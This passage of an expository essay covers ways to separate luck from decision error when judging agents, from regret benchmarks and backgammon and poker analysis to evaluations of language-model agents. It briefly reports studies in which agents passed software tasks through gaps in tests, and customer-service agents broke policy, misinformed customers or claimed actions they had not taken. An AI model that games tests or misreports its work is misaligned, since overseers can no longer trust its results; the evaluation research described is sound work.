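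Their hindsight benchmark gives the planner a fuller record of the past than the player has, but no knowledge of the future. Hindsight regret, as defined earlier, instead uses evidence that arrives after the choice. Their foresight benchmark does use later evidence, but it leaves out the current result, which is usually what people mean when they say that a decision turned out badly.

| Comparison planner | What the planner knows when choosing | Earnings per step | Regret of perfect play |
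|---|---|---|---|
| Best non-anticipative policy | Results of its own past tosses | 0.99 | 0 |
| "Hindsight" benchmark | All past results of both coins | 0.99 | 0 |
| "Foresight" benchmark | All later results of both coins | 0.99 | 0 |
| Clairvoyant | All results, including the current one | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The figures are for the game with the 99 percent coin. Knowing the bag coin's last or next result raises its chance of landing heads to at most 0.505, so neither planner would ever toss it. The foresight benchmark is useful mainly because it is easier to analyse. If nobody replaces the bag coin, its later results reveal what it is now, and foresight regret becomes the ordinary regret that researchers use for games with fixed odds.

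### Planning with hindsight

The clairvoyant benchmark can also guide decisions. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) studies problems in which the uncertain events do not depend on what the agent does. For example, a cloud company's choice of server for a customer's virtual machine does not affect what customers request next. A computer can therefore use an old log of requests to calculate what any policy would have achieved and to find the best plan for that log in hindsight.

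Hindsight planning uses these plans to value the agent's current options. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the most that someone who knew the rest of the log could have gained afterwards. It then averages this total over many logs and recommends the action with the highest average.

Their sailing example shows why averaging matters. A sailor has to choose a route before knowing the wind:

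| Wind | Probability | Time by route 1 | Time by route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

Route 2 is faster by 48 on average, although route 1 is faster on 51 percent of trips. An agent trained to copy whichever route was most often the best would take route 1. This is the same mistake as choosing a drug in Jackson's case by counting how often each one was best. An agent using hindsight planning compares average times and takes route 2.

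Sinclair and colleagues use the example to argue that hindsight reduces the data an agent needs, because a record of past winds lets it compare both routes on every trip instead of learning only about the one it took. They expect the comparison to be precise because the wind usually affects both routes in the same way. In their table, however, the wind that slows one route speeds up the other, so the advantage disappears if we go by the table's averages alone.

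The sailor makes only one decision, so hindsight planning gets it right. It can go wrong when another decision follows. Suppose an agent can release a change now for a certain gain of 5, or wait until tomorrow and then choose between two servers. One server will bring a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 10, and the agent will not be able to tell which is which, so waiting is worth 0 on average. But in every log, a planner who knows the future picks the right server, so hindsight planning gives waiting a value of 10 and ranks it above releasing now. An agent that follows this ranking loses 5 on average compared with releasing now.

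Hindsight planning never undervalues an action, because it values each action as if perfectly informed choices will follow. Overvaluing every action by the same amount does no harm. Sinclair and colleagues therefore define "hindsight bias" as the overestimate for the recommended action minus the overestimate for the truly best one, which is 10 − 0 = 10 in the server example. (Psychologists use the same term for believing, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was.) Sinclair and colleagues prove that the total loss from following the recommendations is at most the sum of these biases over the situations that the agent expects to reach, and that in some problems the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it would if the agent faced the two servers every day.

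The bias is small in several practical problems. In a simulated hiring task, where 100 candidates arrive one at a time and the employer can hire 60, hindsight planning scored 49.85 against 49.9 for the best feasible policy. The gap was larger in an airline booking task with 100 requests, where hindsight planning scored 37.27 against 39.03.

Nobody could compute the best feasible policy for the cloud problem, but the clairvoyant still set a limit on how much any policy could save. In a simulation with 80 physical machines, a policy trained on hindsight plans kept 4.33 fewer machines running than a common packing rule. The researchers' upper bound on this saving, which assumed full knowledge of the requests, was 4.96 machines. No feasible policy can beat the clairvoyant, so a better policy could save at most another 0.63 machines.

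### How far ahead a clairvoyant can be

A score far below the clairvoyant's may reflect poor decisions, or just a problem where foreknowledge is very valuable. For one class of problems, the value of foreknowledge has a firm limit. A gambler sees a series of rewards one at a time and must take or leave each before seeing the next. The gambler can take only one, but knows the odds for each in advance. A prophet who foresees all the rewards takes the largest.

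The *prophet inequality*, which Krengel, Sucheston and Garling established in the 1970s, guarantees that the gambler can expect at least half of what the prophet expects if the rewards are independent and never negative. One way to achieve this is to take the first reward that is at least half the prophet's expected reward.

- With probability p the gambler takes a reward, which is worth at least M/2. This contributes at least p × M/2.
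- The gambler also keeps any excess above M/2. The excesses of all the rewards add up to at least M − M/2 = M/2 on average, and the gambler is still in the game when each reward arrives with probability at least 1 − p. This contributes at least (1 − p) × M/2.

The two contributions add up to at least M/2.

No rule can guarantee the gambler more than half of the prophet's expected reward. Suppose the first reward is certain to be 1, and the second is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The gambler expects 1 whether taking the first reward or waiting for the second. The prophet takes the 100 if it is coming and the 1 otherwise, and expects 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. As the large reward becomes rarer and proportionally larger, the prophet's expectation approaches 2 while the gambler's stays at 1.

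If the gambler and the prophet play this game 1,000 times, the gap between them grows to 990. It grows in proportion to the number of rounds because each round brings new uncertainty, and no later choice can make up for a missed 100. The same is true of the coin game and the repeated deployments, but in the hiring task, an employer who has been too generous early on can be choosier later. For tasks like this, Sinclair and colleagues cite policies whose total shortfall stays below a constant no matter how many candidates apply.

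An agent's share of the clairvoyant's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the problem. A flawless gambler can get 50.3 percent of the prophet's winnings, while a flawless player in the coin game gets 99.5 percent of the clairvoyant's score.

### Seeing a few steps ahead

A judge can also choose a benchmark between the two extremes. Poursoltani and colleagues propose *Δ-regret*, in which the comparison planner sees Δ steps further into the future than the agent. In their example, factory managers set production each morning, knowing that day's orders but not the next day's. With Δ = 0, the planner has the same information as the managers, and with Δ = 1, it also knows the next day's orders. Once Δ covers the whole period, the planner is clairvoyant. If orders come in throughout the day, Δ can be half a day.

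Regret never falls as Δ increases, and its increases show how much advance warning would have helped. In the coin game, the regret of perfect play rises from 0 to 0.005 when the planner can see the current toss and stays there for larger Δ, because today's choice doesn't affect later coins. If new servers took three days to arrive and demand varied independently from day to day, a forecast of tomorrow's demand would not help decide whether to order them, but a three-day forecast might help a lot.

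When the aim is to minimise average regret, the value of Δ does not affect which policy is best, for the same reason as with single choices. Average regret again splits into the value of the extra information and the agent's own shortfall:

Δ-regret = (V_Δ − V\*) + (V\* − the value of the agent's policy)

where V_Δ is what the planner with Δ steps of foresight can expect. The agent could have avoided only the second part. When the decision-maker is averse to risk, a third part appears, and Δ can change which policy is best. In an inventory problem with 16 demand scenarios, Poursoltani and colleagues found that the lowest achievable regret rose with Δ, except when only the worst case counted, where every Δ gave the same figure.

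That exception depends on what the planner may do as well as on what the planner may know. Suppose a company requires its agent to always be able to restore the website after a failure. A planner who foresees that there will be no failure can delete the backups to save money without breaking the requirement, but an agent without foresight could not safely do this. Poursoltani and colleagues show that one can always restate the problem so that the planner may take only steps that were sure to be permissible at the time. This can lower the agent's measured regret, because the benchmark no longer includes risky steps that the rules would have forbidden, but it does not change the agent's best policy.

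### Charging for foresight

Another approach, known as *information relaxation*, lets the planner see everything but penalizes it for using knowledge of the future. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2018) applies this method to repeated choices between options with unknown odds. The penalties may depend on future outcomes, but they must average to zero for any policy that does not use that knowledge.

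In a single deployment, the penalty for the fast route can be its actual result minus its expected value of 8.99. If the change is sound, a planner who deploys it fast gains 10 and loses 1.01 to the penalty. If the change is going to take the site down, the planner loses 1,000, but the penalty is negative and adds 1,008.99. Either way, the fast route is worth 8.99 after the penalty, and the slow route is still worth 5. Foreknowledge no longer helps, so the clairvoyant's score falls from 9.995 to 8.99, the value of the best feasible choice.

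In a sequence of decisions, foreknowledge helps by revealing both the immediate reward and the position the agent will be in afterwards. The ideal penalty offsets both advantages and reduces the clairvoyant's value to exactly V\*, but calculating it requires the value of the best policy from every later position, which is usually impossible to work out. Simpler penalties still give a valid upper limit on V\*, because the planner could always follow the best non-anticipative policy and incur a penalty that averages zero. If simulations show that an agent's policy comes close to such a limit, it must perform nearly as well as the best feasible policy, even if nobody knows what that policy is.

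In the coin game, penalizing the planner for the luck of the current toss is enough. The bag coin is then worth at most 0.505 to the planner, who tosses the steady coin and earns 0.99. The same penalty corrects the mistake about the two servers. A planner who picks the winning server gains 10 but loses 10 to the penalty, so waiting is worth nothing.

Min and colleagues also turn each penalty into a policy. The agent imagines one possible future that fits its current beliefs, finds the best plan for that future after penalties, takes the first step and repeats the process. The ideal penalty produces the best feasible policy, while a more lenient one produces Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling may try an uncertain option even on the last step, when there is no time left to use what it learns. A slightly stricter penalty removes this waste by basing the plan on only as much information about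 each option as the remaining steps could reveal.

### Options that earlier choices closed off

An agent's early choices may rule out plans that were once available. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) ask whether those plans should still count when the agent measures regret later.

They give the example of a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play on the first day and study on the second, or play on both. Each day of play is worth 4 to her. If the exam is hard, she gains 10 by studying on both days, because she does much better than her classmates, and loses 6 if she doesn't study at all. She follows Savage's minimax regret rule, which uses no probabilities.

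| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret, all plans counted | Largest regret on day 2, open plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 | no longer open |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

On the first day she decides to play and then study, which has the smallest maximum regret. By the second day she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the comparison, the most she could get from a hard exam falls from 10 to 4. Studying now has a maximum regret of 4 and playing only 2, so she plays again. She has abandoned her original plan although she has learned nothing new about the exam. If she keeps studying on both days in the comparison, the maximum regret is still 6 for studying and 8 for playing, so she studies as she intended.

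Both approaches have merit. It seems odd for a plan she can no longer carry out to affect what she does next, but if she ignores such plans, she cannot rely on herself to follow the one she chose. Keeping forgone options does not always make her choices consistent once new information arrives, but Halpern and Leung work out conditions under which it does.

The reversal depends on the minimax rule. If the student had thought the two kinds of exam equally likely and maximised expected value, playing on the second day would have been worth 5 and studying 4. Including the lost plan in the comparison adds the same amount to the regret of both options, so playing would have been better by 1 with or without it.

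Options the agent has given up still affect its score, even when it can no longer choose them. Suppose an agent deploys fast when the chance of an outage is 2 percent, a mistake that lowers expected value by 15.2. Errors appear, and the agent rolls the change back for a loss of 50, the best option left. The rollback has no regret relative to the options still open, but it falls 55 short of the slow deployment, which would have gained 5. A judge who penalized the agent for the deployment and then deducted 55 for the rollback would be counting the same mistake twice. Step-by-step grading avoids this by comparing each action only with the alternatives that remained when the agent took it.

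## Separating chance from error in a finished run

A finished run leaves a log of what the agent did and what happened next, along with a single number called the return. Part of the return comes from the agent's choices and part from chance. A judge who knows the value of every situation along the way can separate the two exactly with simple arithmetic.

### An exact account of one run

Let V_t be the value of the agent's position just before step t, meaning the final return it can expect if it plays as well as possible from then on, using only the information it will have at each step. The final return includes anything the agent has already gained or lost. Let Q_t(a) be the final return it can expect if it takes action a at step t and plays as well as possible afterwards. V_t is then the highest Q_t(a) among the available actions.

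The *decision error* is the value that the agent loses through the action it actually takes, a_t:

error_t = V_t − Q_t(a_t)

Then chance plays its part. The site stays up or goes down, and the agent reaches a new position worth V_{t+1}. The *luck term* is the resulting change:

luck_t = V_{t+1} − Q_t(a_t)

Together these give V_{t+1} = V_t − error_t + luck_t. Adding up all the steps cancels the intermediate values and leaves

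return = V_1 − (sum of decision errors) + (sum of luck terms)

Errors are never negative, but luck can be positive or negative. Each luck term averages zero because Q_t(a_t) is the average of V_{t+1} over all the chance outcomes that could follow the action. This holds after bad actions as well as good ones, so no strategy can make an agent lucky on average.

For example, suppose an agent starts a two-step run in a position worth 8:

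| Event | Change | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8 |
| First action, a mistake | −2 | 6 |
| Chance | +3 | 9 |
| Second action, the best available | 0 | 9 |
| Chance | −2 | 7 |

The return is 7, which is 1 below the starting value. The agent lost 2 through poor play and recovered 1 through luck, so comparing only the return with the starting value would understate its error. A better first action would not necessarily have returned 9, because it might have met with different luck.

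In the deployment example, the starting value is 8.99. A fast deployment has no error, and its luck term is +1.01 if the change works and −1,008.99 if the site goes down. A slow deployment has an error of 3.99 and no luck. The error term shows which route is better after one deployment. Results alone take many deployments to show it, because the result of one fast deployment has a standard deviation of about 32, eight times the difference in value between the two routes.

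The split between luck and error is only as accurate as the judge's model. Suppose the judge uses an outage probability of 0.001 when the real rate is 0.01. The judge will then find no errors by an agent that always deploys fast, and will record luck averaging −9.09 per deployment. If luck doesn't average close to zero over a long record, the model's probabilities are most likely wrong.

### Luck and error in backgammon

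Backgammon suits this method well, because everyone knows the odds of the dice and computer programs can estimate the value of any position. Players call this value *equity*, the average amount a player can expect to win, usually in units of the stake. Zare (2000), in *A Measure of Luck*, gives the example of a player with an equity of 0.3 who rolls well, so that the best play would be worth 0.5, but blunders into a position worth 0.4. The luck was +0.2 and the error was 0.1. (The dice come before the choice here, so luck comes first in each turn.)

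With two players, the opponent's errors count in a player's favour. If a player gave up 0.2 through errors and the opponent gave up 0.5, the player's net luck was +0.7 in a win worth 1, or −1.3 in a loss of the same size.

A player who trails 10–0 in a match to 11 points has about a 3 percent chance of winning. Suppose both sides play perfectly from there, and the player draws level at 10–10 but loses the last game. The player's luck was +47 percentage points while catching up and −50 in the last game, for a total of −3. A player who lost 11–0 would have the same total. Zare points out that strong players are also lucky more often than weak ones. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a player whose errors give away 0.2 less than the opponent's needs luck of only +0.8 to win, and gets it in 60 percent of matches. In the other 40 percent the luck is −1.2, so it averages zero.

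Another of his examples shows why a judge should add errors up instead of averaging them. A player can make an error of 0.03 now and have no choice on the next three moves, or play correctly now and face three unfamiliar positions, losing 0.02 in each. The average error per real choice is 0.03 for the first plan and 0.015 for the second, but the totals are 0.03 and 0.06. The player should accept the first error, which counts as one only on the assumption of perfect play afterwards. Similarly, a coding agent that passes up a clever fix it would probably botch makes a small error but avoids a larger one.

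Backgammon programs produce these accounts automatically. GNU Backgammon divides a player's total error by the number of decisions that offered a real choice, according to the *Overall rating* page of its manual. The ratings run from "Supernatural", for a normalised error rate below 0.002, to "Awful!", for one above 0.035. GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* has a similar scale for the dice, which labels a player with luck above 0.10 per move "Cheater :-)". The joke has a serious basis, because the luck of someone who manipulates the dice will not average out.

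### Getting an unbiased answer from an imperfect judge

The programs' estimates of equity are imperfect, which biases the errors they report. In a second article, Zare (2000) explains that the program Snowie would rate its own play as perfect and would favour anyone who played like it. GNU Backgammon's developers similarly warn that if their program's weakest setting analyses a match between itself and a stronger setting, it rates the weaker one as the favourite.

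Zare's remedy is to subtract the luck from the result of the match instead of adding up errors, and whatever remains must be skill. The judge measures the luck of each roll by comparing the program's estimate after that roll with the average of its estimates after all possible rolls. Suppose the program values a position at 0.2, but half the rolls lead to positions it values at 1 and the other half to positions it values at −1. Compared with 0.2, a good roll appears to bring luck of 0.8 and a bad one −1.2, which average −0.2 instead of zero. If the judge instead compares each roll with the average of the two outcomes, the luck is +1 or −1, and it averages zero even if all the program's estimates are wrong.

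Zare tried both methods on a match that the program Jellyfish won against Snowie. Jellyfish's result was +1 and its estimated luck was +0.865, so by subtraction it had outplayed Snowie by 0.135, or about 6.8 percentage points of winning chances. When a stronger setting of Snowie added up the errors directly, Snowie came out ahead by 0.8 points. Zare thought the direct method was probably more accurate for this one match, because subtraction leaves some luck in the estimate. Over many matches, though, that luck averages out, while the direct method's bias remains.

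### AIVAT and poker

Poker is harder to analyse because players hide their cards and good players randomise their actions. Its results are also extremely noisy. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

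AIVAT stands for action-informed value assessment tool. For each chance event, such as the deal of a card, it adds a correction to the result:

correction = (average estimated value over all possible cards) − (estimated value of the card dealt)

Suppose a player has a one-in-four chance of a good card, and AIVAT's estimates are 8 chips for a good card and 0 for a bad one. The average is 2, so AIVAT subtracts 6 from the result after a good card and adds 2 after a bad one. These corrections average ¼ × (−6) + ¾ × 2 = 0. If the estimate for a good card were an absurd −4, the average would be −1 and the corrections would be +3 and −1, which also average zero. Bad estimates make the results noisier, but they can't favour either player. Players also can't improve their scores by changing their play to suit AIVAT.

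An older method, MIVAT, made this correction for cards. AIVAT uses the full strategy of at least one player to make the same correction for that player's random choices, so a lucky bluff no longer distorts the result. It also uses that strategy to average over all the hidden cards the player might have held. This doesn't require the opponent's strategy, because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

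Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a program played against itself and its true average was therefore zero:

| Method | Average result per hand (chips) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won or lost | 0.039 | 25.96 |
| Correction for the cards (MIVAT) | 0.020 | 21.29 |
| MIVAT plus averaging over hidden cards and game-ending actions | 0.026 | 16.07 |
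| AIVAT | 0.002 | 8.10 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 69 percent and the variance by about 90 percent, so it needs only a tenth as many hands to reach the same certainty. It did this with rough estimates from a heavily simplified version of the game. In a tiny poker game that the researchers could solve almost exactly, it cut the standard deviation by 99.8 percent when the program played itself, but by only 75 percent when the opponent called or raised at random, because the estimates assumed a better opponent.

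A correction of this size can change whether a player appears to have won or lost. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against human professionals and lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After the AIVAT correction, the result was an average gain of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25.

AIVAT measures how well a strategy does on average against particular opponents. It does not identify mistakes, and it counts a player's own randomness as luck. If an agent tossed a coin to choose between the fast and slow routes, AIVAT would cancel out the effect of the toss, whereas the accounts described earlier would record an error of 3.99 every time the toss selected the slow route.

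### Substitutes for language-model agents

Nobody can compute the value of a half-finished software patch, or the odds that a customer will change their mind halfway through a conversation. AIVAT works even with bad estimates of value, but it requires the exact probabilities of the chance events it corrects for. A developer could restart an agent many times from a saved point and average the results, but this would give the value if the agent keeps playing as it does, rather than if it plays as well as possible. It also wouldn't work for actions that can't be undone. Researchers have therefore looked for other standards.

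*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's run with those of other agents that succeeded at the same task. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems where an agent succeeds if its patch passes the tests. For each task, the researchers merge several successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They score every run from 0 to 100 against a map built without that run. The score depends partly on how much of the map the run covers and partly on whether the agent explores the code, changes it and checks the change in a sensible order.

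Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7 percent) scored below 47, and the researchers call these "Lucky Passes". Their share of each model's successes ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1. In 42 of the Lucky Passes, the agent reached a working patch by repeated trial and error, and in 41 it made a partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps.

The method involves no probabilities, so this isn't luck in the accounting sense. Trial and error may be a good policy when tests take little effort to run, and Sahoo and colleagues class 15 of the 122 as valid solutions that took an unusual route. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. It was the threshold that best separated passing runs from failing ones on a different score, and the researchers then applied it to the quality score, which gives every passing run 10 extra points.

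A standard can also come from the written rules the agent was given. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied customer-service agents in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates an airline and an online shop. They count a success as "corrupt" if the agent broke company policy, misinformed the customer, claimed to have done something it had not done, or ignored what the customer wanted or asked. The language model GPT-5 checked each transcript for these faults.

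Between 27 and 78 percent of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3's success rate was 68 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking's was 61. Excluding corrupt successes, Mistral's rate fell to 16 percent and Kimi's to 27, which put Kimi ahead. GPT-5's rate fell from 79 to 58 percent but was still the highest.

The company's rules are a fair standard in one respect, because the agent had them when it acted. But GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models being judged, the situation Zare warned about in backgammon. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting by hand and agreed with the judge in about 94 percent of cases. That review can't show how many violations the judge missed, or whether it missed more in GPT-5's own transcripts. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bad reasoning that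 happens to produce correct behaviour.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring decision-time regret. The researchers had a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid in which it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to estimate where the model believed it was. They then inferred from its choices how much it valued each position.

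They then split the regret of each action using the same identity as for single decisions. The *belief–action gap* is the decision-time regret of the action under the decoded beliefs, and the rest is the value of knowing the true position:

| | Total regret | Belief–action gap | Value of knowing the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| After reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |

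When the model reasoned before acting, total regret fell by 15 percent and the gap fell by 43 percent. The decoded beliefs also became vaguer, so the drop in total regret greatly understates how much the model's choices improved.

These figures depend on some unreliable measurements. The model could see the whole grid, so it had no good reason to be uncertain about its position, and the apparent uncertainty may come partly from the probes. On positions absent from the probes' training data, their accuracy in locating the agent fell from 35 percent before reasoning to 13 percent after it. The inferred values predicted only 29 percent of the model's choices before reasoning and 45 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. The values were also fitted separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap may reflect a change of scale.

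If we infer an agent's values from the same choices we are judging, an agent that makes the same mistake every time will appear to prefer the result. The gap can then only reveal departures from the agent's usual pattern.

**Consistency.** Helzner's sensitivity test also judges an agent by its own beliefs and values, but it needs only a set of choices, not access to the model's internal activity. It shares the main weakness of the belief–action gap, which is that an agent can act well on unjustified beliefs.

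The earlier example of the agent that deployed fast and succeeded shows how much the choice of standard matters. The agent believed the chance of an outage was 0.001, but it could have read logs that indicated a chance of 0.01.

| Standard | Verdict on deploying fast |
|---|---|
| The result alone | Success |
| Other successful runs | Probably good |
| Written rules | Bad only if the rules required a slow rollout or a look at the logs |
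| The agent's own beliefs | No error |
| What the evidence supported | Error of 5.1 |

Other successful runs are a poor guide here because 99 in 100 fast deployments succeed even at the worse odds. A map built from successful runs would include many fast deployments and none of the outages. The mistake shows up only under the last standard, which requires someone to work out what the logs supported.

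### When later information leaks in

Judges usually work from a finished run when they reconstruct what the agent could have known, so they may already know how it ended. If that knowledge influences the reconstruction, they are measuring hindsight regret and calling it decision-time regret.

Tests on past events are especially vulnerable to knowledge of the outcome. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to forecast an election held before its training data ends. The model may have read the result during training, and telling it to pretend that it is still the week before the vote does not remove that knowledge. If the model is the agent under test, recalling the result will look like predicting it. If the model is the judge, its estimate of the odds at the time may be biased towards the actual result.

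Even slight hindsight can change a verdict. Suppose a judge knows that a deployment caused an outage and tries to recover the original odds of one in 1,000, but gives a small weight w to the known outcome. The judge's estimate is then (1 − w) × 0.001 + w. The slow route looks better once this estimate passes about 0.005, which happens when w is just 0.4 percent. A judge who gave the outcome a weight of 1 percent would therefore condemn the right choice.

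The luck terms can help detect a leak. An agent that remembers which changes caused outages might deploy only those slowly. Judged by the original odds, it makes an error of 3.99 once in 1,000 deployments, and its luck averages +1.009. Its average return of 9.995 matches the clairvoyant's and exceeds 8.99, the most an agent without foreknowledge can average, so it is too lucky, like the backgammon cheat. The evidence builds up slowly because it consists of outages that didn't happen. An agent without foreknowledge that always deployed fast would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 deployments without an outage.

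In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) measured how much damage a leak can do in poker. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased holds for any set of estimates, but only if nobody chooses them after seeing the cards. In the earlier example, someone who had seen the card could make the correction positive every time by using the absurd estimates after a good card (+3) and the sensible estimates after a bad one (+2).

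Kim and Sandholm did this with the 10,000 Pluribus hands, correcting only for the cards because they did not have the program's strategy. When they adjusted the estimates to make the results look as precise as possible, all 14 players appeared to be winning more than 2 big blinds per hand. Players regard 0.1 as immense, and they can't all win, since every chip won is lost by someone else. When the researchers adjusted the estimates to support a chosen conclusion, they could show from the same hands that each player had won and that each had lost. Even the weakest of these results had a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰, which means that chance alone would almost never produce it if the method were sound. They know of no published evaluation that made this mistake, and they stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

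Milder leaks of the same kind affect the substitutes for language-model agents. Sahoo and colleagues count inspecting files that no successful run needed as waste, but the agent may have had no way to know the files were irrelevant without looking. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the judge sees the task's answer key as well as the company's rules. They found that some of the benchmark's task definitions left out legitimate ways of handling a request, so a judge relying on the key could mark down an agent that followed the rules.

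Kim and Sandholm advise setting the estimates before looking at the data. Where there is no separate data to learn from, they divide the hands into ten parts and evaluate each part with estimates learned from the other nine, so that no hand influences its own correction. This prevents the bias, but noisy estimates can still increase the standard error. Their own estimates, learned from only 1,000 hands at a time, raised it from 88 to 99 for Pluribus. It fell to 75 when they gave less weight to hands where the estimates were uncertain, at the risk of a small bias. Compared with the raw results, this reduces the number of hands needed by about 27 percent. The 43 percent reduction they report is relative to their own unweighted method.

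Researchers can apply the same principle to language models by testing them on events from after their training data ends. Developers can also have an agent record its odds, and the evidence behind them, before each important action. The agent may not have based its choice on the recorded odds, but the outcome cannot have influenced them.

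## Rare adverse outcomes

The odds an agent records before acting may be wrong. Outcomes eventually reveal the error, but if the event is a rare disaster, this takes a long time, and the outcomes are usually misleading until then.

Suppose an outage in the deployment example loses 10,000 instead of 1,000, and its probability is still 0.001. The fast route now has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −0.01, so the slow route, worth 5, is better. Yet 99.9 percent of fast deployments work, and each of these looks like the right choice afterwards.

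| | Change works | Site goes down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-time regret, fast | 5.01 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Realised-outcome regret, fast | 0 | 10,005 | 10.005 |
| Realised-outcome regret, slow | 5 | 0 | 4.995 |

Decision-time regret includes the risk at every deployment, whereas realised-outcome regret is zero until an outage occurs and then enormous. The averages of the two routes still differ by 5.01, but it takes a long record to see this. The chance of 1,000 fast deployments without an outage is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. More than a third of agents with this bad policy would therefore have had no outage by then, and would have earned twice as much as an agent that always deployed slowly.

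### What a clean record shows

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure would be above 95 percent, so n runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence.

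A thousand deployments without an outage only bound the outage rate at 0.003, and at that rate a fast deployment would be worth −20. Fast is better than slow only if 10 − 10,010p is more than 5, so the outage rate p must be below about 0.0005. Lowering the bound that far takes about 6,000 clean deployments. With the original loss of 1,000, about 600 would be enough, so the number of clean deployments an agent needs grows in proportion to the size of the loss.

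The bound assumes that the runs are independent, that they all carry the same risk and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Six thousand small text edits are weak evidence about the risk of a database change. An agent with an outage rate of 0.0001 would be right to deploy fast, but it has a 45 percent chance of failing the test by causing at least one outage in 6,000 runs.

The bound also does not give the probability that the rate is below 3/n. That probability depends on what the judge knew before the runs began, which also determines how much a single disaster should change the judge's mind.

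### What one disaster should change

The *beta distribution* is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the judge updates it by adding 1 to *a* after a failure or 1 to *b* after a success. It therefore works like a record of *a* failures and *b* successes, although *a* and *b* need not be whole numbers.

Suppose the loss is 1,000 again, and two judges both estimate the outage rate at 0.001. One bases the estimate on the equivalent of 1,000 earlier runs and the other on only 100. Then a fast deployment takes the site down.

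| Prior | Rate before | Rate after | Value of fast after | Updated-model regret of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 7.98 | 0 |
| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.001 | 0.011 | −1.0 | 6.0 |

After the same outage, one judge still considers fast the better route, while the other now considers it the worse one. Fast remains the better route if the judge's prior is worth more than about 250 runs of earlier evidence. The original decision had no decision-time regret under either prior, so the second judge should condemn continuing the policy, not the original decision.

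An estimate based on weak evidence also falls faster after clean runs. After 1,000 of them, the second judge's estimate would have fallen to about 0.0001, and an outage would then only have returned it to 0.001. If the loss were 10,000, the first judge would need about 1,000 clean runs before fast had the higher expected value, but the second would need only about 100. Both figures are far below the 6,000 required by the 95 percent bound, because comparing expected values takes only an average estimate of the rate, whereas the bound has to rule out nearly every rate that would make fast a mistake. A judge who relies on a weak prior and a short clean record can be badly wrong about a rare disaster, and a large loss makes that error more serious.

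### Estimating failures without waiting for them

Running the system repeatedly and counting failures is a poor way to measure a small probability. As Lam and Meesena (2026) explain in *Safe Start*, the most likely result is no failures, which gives an estimate of zero. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the true rate, p, takes about 100/p runs, which is 100,000 for a one-in-1,000 event and 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion event.

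*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in a test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose outages happen only during traffic spikes. A tester knows from logs that 1 percent of deployments meet a spike, but doesn't know that a spike causes an outage one time in ten. The tester can simulate a spike in every trial and multiply the share of trials that end in an outage by 0.01 to estimate the overall outage rate. About 900 of these trials give the same precision as 100,000 ordinary ones.

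The method works badly if the tester misjudges where failures come from. Lam and Meesena call such methods "double-edged swords". Suppose a corrupted database also takes the site down in one in 1,000 of the deployments that meet no spike, so that the true outage rate is about 0.002. A tester who simulates only spikes will never see a database outage. A tester who leaves 1 percent of 900 trials without a spike will run about nine such trials, with less than a 1 percent chance of seeing one. The estimate will almost always be near 0.001, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. If a database outage does turn up, it has to represent so many untested runs that it adds 0.11 to the estimate, about 55 times the true rate. Nearly every estimate is therefore wrong, even though the estimates are correct on average.

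No simple condition, like a traffic spike, makes a language model's harmful answers more common, so researchers alter the model instead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) add a vector to a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

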